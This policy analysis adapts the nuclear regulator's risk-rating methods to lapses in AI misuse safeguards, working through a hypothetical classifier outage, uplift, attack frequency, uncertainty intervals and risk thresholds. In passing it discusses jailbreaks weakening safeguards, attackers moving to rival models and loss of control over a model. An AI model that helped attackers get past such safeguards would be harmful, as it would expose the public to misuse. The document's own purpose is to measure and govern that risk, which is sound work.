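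The chance that an attack succeeds is easier to measure than the frequency of attacks. In force-on-force exercises, mock attackers try to destroy enough safety equipment to cause a meltdown. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed, and that about 5% to 10% of plants still fail each year. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and is criticising the NRC's April 2026 decision to let operators run the exercises while it observes.

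These failure rates correspond to p in the AI formula. Converting them to a yearly frequency of meltdowns requires knowing how often attacks occur. If attackers struck a given plant once in 10,000 years, a 5% failure rate would give 5 × 10⁻⁶ meltdowns a year, which would be White on the scale for equipment faults. If they struck once in a million years, the same failure rate would give 5 × 10⁻⁸, which would be Green.

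Some experts think analysts could estimate attack frequencies. The National Academies' *Security Risk Assessment* (2016) calls attack probabilities the hardest input, but likens security analysis to reactor safety analysis in the early 1970s, when sceptics considered accidents too rare and uncertain for anyone to estimate their likelihood. The report suggests that security analysis could make similar progress, relying heavily on expert judgement.

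The evidence is very thin, however. Only 26 of about 140,000 entries in a public terrorism database refer to commercial nuclear facilities. The National Academies describe one industry method that begins with two considerations: large terrorist attacks happen less than once a year in the United States, and an attack on the nuclear industry would hit only one of the 103 reactors then operating. Taken alone, these put the attack frequency below about 0.01 a year per reactor. With a 5% failure rate, this limit allows up to 5 × 10⁻⁴ meltdowns a year per reactor, which is in the Red range. In June 2025, the American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body, was still working on guidance for estimating attack likelihood and called the topic "challenging and controversial".

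Attempts at fraud and common cybercrime are frequent enough to count, so AI developers are better placed than the NRC to estimate a baseline for them. For mass-casualty attacks, the NRC's security process is a closer precedent than ΔCDF.

### Baseline drift

Even a well-measured AI baseline may be out of date within months. A new model can increase the uplift, a new jailbreak can weaken an intact safeguard, and a rival's release can give blocked attackers another model to use. The table applies such changes to the invented lapse. In the last three rows, a new model has doubled the uplift to 4 in 1,000.

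| Situation | Successes per 1,000 attempts, intact | Successes per 1,000 attempts, degraded | Risk ratio | Added by the lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| New model | 1.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| New model, and a jailbreak gets half of attackers past the intact safeguard | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| New model, and all blocked attackers switch to a rival with half its uplift | 3.1 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

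The lapse adds the same amount in the first and last rows, but in the last row the baseline with the safeguard intact is nearly three times as high and the risk ratio is much lower. An analyst who combined the baseline from one row with the ratio from the other would get the wrong increase.

Drift matters more when the assessment is slow. The NRC aims to complete a rating within 255 days of identifying a problem. A reactor's baseline usually changes little in that time, but an AI developer may have replaced both the model and its safeguards. The analyst should therefore use the values that applied during the lapse, which requires dated records of user numbers, safeguard tests and the rival models available at the time.

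Drift also weakens the evidence from a clean record. Three years without an event may span several models. If the current model and safeguards have been in use for three months, only those months count, and the upper bound is 12 events a year.

Touzet and colleagues recommend updating risk models repeatedly with new evaluations, incidents and test results. If a regulator did this, two identical lapses could receive different ratings because the world had changed between them. The difference would be correct as a measure of expected harm, but it would make the ratings a poor record of whether a developer's own performance had improved.

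### Partial remedies

Several measures avoid or reduce the need for a baseline, but each can rank only some findings.

| Measure | What it can rank | What it cannot rank |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | Faults that affect the same threat at the same developer | Faults that affect different threats |
| Risk achievement worth | Safeguards, by how much their total loss would matter | Partial faults, or several faults at once |
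| Conventional reference level | Lapses at different developers, in agreed units | Lapses by their actual expected harm |
| Precursor records | Near misses, by how close they came to harm | Threats that have produced no near misses |

The simplest ratio, which a paired safeguard evaluation gives directly, is the increase in the share of attackers who get past the safeguard. In the invented case, that share rises from 5% to 100%, a factor of 20. The risk rises by a factor of only 2.7, because some attackers succeed without the model. Calculating the 2.7 requires the model's uplift relative to the chance of success without it. If nobody knows that relative uplift, the factor of 20 serves as an upper limit on the risk ratio.

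An analyst can multiply R − 1, where R is the risk ratio, by the lapse's duration of 36.5 days to get 63 days, so the lapse added as much risk as 63 days of normal operation. This calculation doesn't require estimates of attempts or harm, and a developer could use it to compare lapses of different lengths. It would be misleading for comparing lapses that affect different threats, because the baseline risks can differ. Tripling a risk of $10,000 a year adds $20,000 of harm a year, whereas raising a risk of $1 billion a year by 1% adds $10 million a year.

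Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the nuclear industry's ratio for the complete loss of one component. It is the CDF with the component failed, divided by the baseline CDF. In the invented plant, RAW is 20 for the first generator and 10 for the second. The earlier result for the second generator follows directly:

ΔCDF = baseline CDF × (RAW − 1) × f = 10⁻⁵ × 9 × 0.1 = 9 × 10⁻⁶

A developer could calculate the same ratio for each safeguard and use it to decide which ones to test most often. The invented classifier has a RAW of 2.7. If it had let half of all attackers through while intact, its RAW would be 1.5. A low value can therefore mean that other safeguards would compensate for the loss, or that this safeguard did little even when intact.

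A regulator could also set the baseline by convention. It might assume 20 serious attempts a year for every 100 million users and a fixed harm per success, then apply these values to every developer. Findings would then be comparable, although the dollar figures would not be estimates of actual harm. To compare a cyber lapse with a biological one, the regulator would have to choose how much weight to give each threat, and the ranking would largely reflect that choice.

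The NRC uses a similar convention for security. Plants must be able to defend against a design basis threat, an attacking force whose size and abilities the NRC specifies. According to the National Academies, an industry-led assessment of US plants showed that meeting this standard did not necessarily make the risk negligible. An AI developer could likewise perform well against the conventional baseline while facing more attackers than the regulator assumed.

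Precursor records could eventually provide an absolute level of risk. For each near miss, an analyst would estimate the chance that it would have ended in harm, and the sum of these chances over a year would estimate the yearly number of harmful events. Forty near misses with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each would give 0.04 a year. Precursors also make a clean record more informative. If one in 100 precursors leads to harm, three years without any precursor would rule out harm rates above about 0.01 a year, provided somebody would have noticed the precursors.

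Near-miss records depend on complete reporting. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more near misses than a careless one, so a regulator shouldn't rank developers by the count. The attack on Hugging Face and the intrusions during Anthropic's tests could be early entries. Each entry would need to state which safeguards failed, which held and what stopped the event, so that analysts could recalculate the chance of harm for newer models.

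## Calculating, rating and reporting one hypothetical finding

In this hypothetical case, a developer's policy requires it to test its misuse classifier after every update. On 1 June, an engineer installs a faulty update and skips the test, and the classifier stops blocking anything. The developer notices the failure at the end of the month and restores the old version, which passes its test on 1 July. The skipped test is the performance deficiency, and the inactive classifier is the degraded condition.

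### The inputs and the central result

Every value in the table is illustrative.

| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Reference state | Same model and users, classifier working as specified |
| Exposure time, T | 30 days, or 0.082 years |
| Serious attempts, A | 20 a year |
| Chance of success, classifier intact | 0.001 |
| Chance of success, classifier off | 0.003 |
| Harm per success, H | $5 million |

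These are the figures from the earlier lapse, simplified by assuming that the intact classifier stops practically every attacker. The number of successful attacks that the lapse added is then

0.082 × 20 × (0.003 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0033

This corresponds to one extra successful attack for every 300 such lapses. At $5 million per attack, the incremental risk is about $16,000. The expected number of serious attempts in the 30 days is only 1.6, and if attempts are independent, there is roughly a one in five chance that nobody made any.

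### How wide the uncertainty is

The attempt rate and the added chance of success are both largely guesses. Suppose the analyst is 90% confident that each is within a factor of ten of its central value. The 90% range is then 2 to 200 a year for the attempt rate and 0.0002 to 0.02 for the added chance of success. Suppose also that the errors are independent and lognormal, so that each estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by that factor.

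Each input's interval extends one power of ten in either direction. Independent errors partly offset each other, so the interval for the product extends √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, powers of ten instead of 2. Since 10 to the power of 1.41 is about 26, the analyst divides and multiplies 0.0033 by 26 to get a 90% interval for the added successes of 0.00013 to 0.085, or about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 12. If the harm per success is also uncertain by a factor of ten, the interval for the incremental risk runs from about $300 to $890,000.

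The central figure of 0.0033 is a median, so the true value is as likely to be above it as below. The mean is about 0.023, seven times as high, because a few very large values raise it. The mean is in principle the correct figure for expected harm, and the NRC uses means in its ratings. But this mean depends heavily on the upper ends of two guessed distributions, so an analyst should report it with the median and the interval.

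The assumption of independence also needs checking. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that most current models assume independent inputs, although this is rarely justified. Modelling the links is laborious, because five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45. The invented case has only one pair of uncertain inputs, but they may well be linked, since a model that helps attackers more could also attract more of them. If the logarithms of the two inputs had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would widen to between 0.00006 and 0.18.

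### Which input matters most

With the original assumptions, the two uncertain inputs contribute equally to the width of the interval. The next table shows how the interval changes when the analyst learns more about one or both inputs, or is also unsure of the dates.

| State of knowledge | 90% interval for added successes |
|---|---|
| Attempts and added chance each within a factor of 10 | 0.00013 to 0.085 |
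| Same, with exposure time uncertain by a factor of 2 | 0.00012 to 0.092 |
| Attempts within a factor of 10, added chance within a factor of 2 | 0.0003 to 0.036 |
| Attempts and added chance each within a factor of 2 | 0.0012 to 0.0088 |

Uncertainty about the dates hardly affects the result. Once the analyst knows the added chance to within a factor of 2, the attempt rate accounts for about 92% of the remaining variance on the logarithmic scale. A safeguard evaluation alone could not narrow the estimate of the added chance that far, because it does not measure the model's uplift. If the uplift is still uncertain by a factor of ten, even a perfect safeguard evaluation leaves the interval almost as wide as before.

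Doubling the exposure time or the number of attempts doubles the added successes.

| Change to the case | Added successes | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0033 | 3 |
| Lapse lasts 60 days | 0.0066 | 3 |
| Wider deployment brings 40 attempts a year | 0.0066 | 3 |
| Both of these | 0.013 | 3 |
| News of the lapse doubles attempts only while the classifier is off | 0.0082 | 6 |

The third row assumes that attempts rise in proportion to deployment, but whether they do depends on who the new users are. In the first four rows, attempts and harm per success are the same with the classifier on or off, so the risk ratio stays at 3. In the last row, the lapse itself attracts attackers, so the ratio rises to 6.

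The ratio is still only as reliable as the two success probabilities. If the analyst has misjudged how hard the attack is for everyone, both probabilities may be wrong by the same factor, and the ratio remains 3. But if the analyst is sure of the 0.001 probability but unsure of the model's uplift, an added chance of 0.0002 to 0.02 gives a ratio of 1.2 to 21.

### Why the nuclear colour bands do not fit

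Rating 0.0033 on the NRC's scale would make no sense, because the scale's thresholds are for core damage, and a $5 million attack on a company is a far smaller harm. Read as a yearly frequency, 0.0033 would be Red, at 33 times the threshold.

Core damage is a defined event that a plant model can calculate, but AI has no agreed equivalent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety policies of 12 developers and found very different definitions of serious harm. OpenAI's was the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Jackson and colleagues summarise the definition in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The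 attack in the invented case would be far too small to meet any of these definitions.

Even when the harm is agreed, its probability depends on what the analyst counts as one event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the chance of harm can be low for a single interaction and high for a year of use by many people. In the invented case, the lapse added a probability of 1 in 500 per serious attempt and about 1 in 300 over the whole lapse. If the model answered a billion requests a day, the added probability per request would be about 1 in 9 trillion. A regulator would have to choose the unit before setting any threshold.

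The NRC could take its thresholds for findings from its existing guidance on changes to a plant's licensing basis, and it could attach a meaning to each colour. In the NRC's current manual chapter, White means acceptable performance outside the normal range of risk, Yellow means acceptable performance with a significant loss of safety margin, and Red may mean that the loss of margin is unacceptable. These descriptions depend on a prior decision about how much risk is tolerable. None of the 12 frontier AI policies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed expressed a tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none documented how the company had arrived at its tolerance. Several companies have changed their policies since the review.

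The bands are also too narrow for the uncertainty in the estimate. White and Yellow each span one power of ten, whereas the interval in the invented case spans 2.8. Suppose a regulator set boundaries for added successes at 0.001 and 0.01, with further bands above and below. The median of 0.0033 would fall in the middle band, but there would be only a 44% chance that the true value was in that band, a 27% chance that it was lower and a 29% chance that it was higher. The mean of 0.023 would fall in the next band up, so the choice between median and mean would change the rating.

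### Proposals for AI risk thresholds and tiers

Most developers avoid the problem by basing their decisions on thresholds for what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes these capability thresholds as a proxy for risk that leaves out the likelihood and severity of harm. They help a developer decide whether to release a model, but they can't distinguish a one-hour lapse in the model's safeguards from a one-year lapse.

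*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes direct limits on risk. For example, one limit might be that a model must not increase the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Such limits would put cyber and biological risks in common units. Setting them in advance would also make it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it had estimated was acceptable.

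The main drawback is that the estimates are unreliable. The proposal therefore recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. A risk threshold should inform a decision without determining it. Exceeding one might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

Risk thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. In the invented case, a developer could bring the central result just under 0.001 by assuming 6 attempts a year instead of 20, and an outsider would struggle to prove that assumption wrong. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that regulators check the estimates, or that companies have different assessors estimate separate steps of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the total.

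Many industries set two limits on risk. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and an operator must reduce risk between the limits as far as is reasonably practicable. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

A regulator could also use two limits to handle a wide interval. It could treat a finding as serious if the whole interval was above the upper limit, treat it as minor if the whole interval was below the lower limit, and otherwise ask for more evidence. With limits of 0.0001 and 0.1 added successes, the invented finding would need more evidence.

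*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) is a report on a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm and deciding in advance which protections each tier requires. In one example, a relatively insignificant harm is acceptable at a probability of 85% but not 95%, and a serious harm is acceptable at 1% but not 5%. The number of tiers and the cutoffs should depend on society's tolerance for risk, but Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how society would make that choice.

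Coarser bands would make ratings more stable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a 2025 proposal for a matrix with ten risk levels, which combines likelihood bands with severity levels from marginal to globally catastrophic. For the invented finding, a band centered on the central result would have to span about three powers of ten to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. Bands that wide would usually put a 30-day lapse and a one-year lapse of the same classifier in the same category.

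### Who should decide what is tolerable

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that democratic institutions should set AI thresholds, but that AI companies and organisations focused on AI safety have taken over the decision. They say these groups invoke an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify weaker standards than other dangerous technologies have to meet. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, and write mainly about military and safety-critical uses of AI.

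Their model is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to the level of everyday risks people normally accept, about 1 death per 10,000 people a year. He thought technologists in a democracy should only quantify the risk and leave society's representatives to decide how much is acceptable.

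This principle is less disputed than the tone of the criticism suggests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls regulators the most legitimate bodies to set limits, and Caputo and colleagues call how to set them an important political question that governments have so far left to companies. Legislators can define a catastrophic harm, as they did in SB 53, but that law leaves developers to set their own thresholds. In Starr's view, an analyst may calculate the 0.0033 but should not decide whether to rate it White or Red.

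The calculation also involves value judgements. Starr noted that people may consider it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each. The formula for incremental risk treats equal totals alike, so one attack that costs a company $5 million counts the same as 10,000 frauds of $500. Khlaaf and Myers West report that Starr associated autocratic societies with an almost automatic process that equates the social cost of an accident with its expected direct cost. A rating derived mechanically from expected dollars would resemble that process. An assessor can reduce the problem by reporting who would bear the harm as well as the total.

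### What a usable report would contain

The NRC already asks for much of the necessary information when it rates a finding without a full risk calculation. Its *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria*, last revised in October 2024, requires staff to list the assumptions that most influence the result, show how changing them affects it, and identify gaps in the information. The table adapts these requirements to the hypothetical finding.

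| Entry | Invented case |
|---|---|
| Deficiency | Developer skipped a test that its own policy required |
| Reference state | Same model and users, classifier as specified |
| Dates | 1 June to 1 July, from the change log and the passed test |
| Measured loss | Share of testers who got past: almost none before, all during the lapse |
| Volume exposed | All public traffic, with about 1.6 serious attempts expected |
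| Risk ratio | 3, or 1.2 to 21 if only the uplift is uncertain |
| Added successes | Median 0.0033, mean 0.023, 90% interval 0.00013 to 0.085 |
| Harm | Median $16,000, 90% interval $300 to $890,000, borne by the attacked companies |
| Assumption that would change the rating | Attempt rate, if below about 6 or above about 61 a year |
| Main information gap | No direct count of serious attempts |

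The attempt-rate entry uses the invented boundaries at 0.001 and 0.01. It is probably the most useful entry for a developer that wants to contest the rating, because it identifies the evidence that would matter. The NRC has found that the hardest part of opening model-based ratings to scrutiny is giving outsiders a way to test how sensitive the result is to the main assumptions. A short spreadsheet would be enough for that test with two lognormal inputs.

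In its qualitative process, the NRC also considers whether other layers of protection remained, whether the same fault affected other equipment, and what staff could have done to recover. For an AI finding, the assessor would record whether refusal training and account bans were still working, whether other products used the faulty update, and whether the developer searched the June conversations for misuse. If the developer found two serious attempts, the assessor could use that count instead of 1.6, after allowing for attempts the search missed.

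Some entries could help attackers, especially a description of how the safeguard failed. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, which gives different readers different amounts of detail. A public version could leave out the technical cause and still give the dates, the ratio and the intervals.

### False precision

Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper doubted that the available data justify more complex models. When evidence is sparse, more detail can create a "false sense of accuracy" and make the result very sensitive to poorly grounded assumptions. Touzet and colleagues, who argue for quantitative models of AI risk, also warn against giving numbers too much weight because they look precise. The figure of 0.0033 looks more precise than it is, since it has two significant digits but the true value could plausibly be 26 times higher or lower.

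The NRC describes its risk models as "thinking frameworks" for people with technical knowledge, who should accept or challenge each assumption. It values the insights into how a plant operates more than the resulting number. It warns that people without training in risk analysis tend to use the models as a "black box". Experienced inspectors go through an 18- to 24-month NRC programme before they run independent analyses.

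The invented case supports part of this argument. The calculation showed that better dates would hardly narrow the result, that a perfect safeguard evaluation would leave most of the uncertainty in place, and that the number of serious attempts could determine the rating. These conclusions don't depend on 0.0033 being correct, and an analyst who only called the lapse "moderate" would have missed them.

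The NRC can draw on decades of data on equipment failures, but no comparable data exist for AI models. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can validate a risk model without comparing it with real outcomes, yet people model catastrophes to prevent them. They suggest partial checks, such as testing whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays the same when different experts supply the estimates. They also recommend running several models with different assumptions. Two models' estimates of yearly damage might differ tenfold, but it would still be useful if both ranked the same protection as most valuable.

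An analyst can also limit false precision when presenting the result. "Between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, most likely a few in 1,000" is a better summary for a general reader than 0.0033. The unrounded figures belong in the appendix, where other analysts can check the arithmetic.

### When to give no number

The NRC uses qualitative criteria when it has no suitable tool, when a finding is particularly complex, or when methods for modelling the accident are undeveloped. Staff are not allowed to switch to them merely because another method gave a rating that seems too high or too low. An AI regulator would need the same rule, because otherwise a developer or an assessor could calculate the number and call it too uncertain only when they disliked it.

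For AI findings, there seem to be three situations in which an assessor should not publish an estimate of added harm:

- No incident data or specialist judgement supports a range for the number of attempts, or for the harm per success. The assessor can still report the risk ratio if tests and trials support it.
- Nobody can reconstruct the degraded safeguard or put useful bounds on how much protection it lost. The assessor can report the dates and describe the fault.
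- The interval covers every possible rating, so the number could not affect the decision.

Loss of control over a model will often belong in the first group. Caputo and colleagues consider the severity of such harms hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. Where the error bars are unacceptably large, they recommend basing the tiers on scenarios, with the highest tier for a harmful scenario that plays out in full and lower tiers for parts of it. If scenarios are unworkable too, they would base the tiers on the model's capabilities.

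A rough calculation can still be useful when an estimate is withheld. The NRC's qualitative process starts with one, using reasonably conservative assumptions, to see which colours it can exclude. If the classifier in the invented case had been off for one hour, even 200 attempts a year and an added chance of 0.02 would give fewer than 0.0005 added successes. That would exclude any rating above 0.001, provided that attackers already mid-attempt could not collect all they needed within the hour. If they could, and each attempt lasted 30 days, about 16 attempts would be in progress when the classifier failed. The added successes could then reach 0.33, and the rough calculation would exclude very little.
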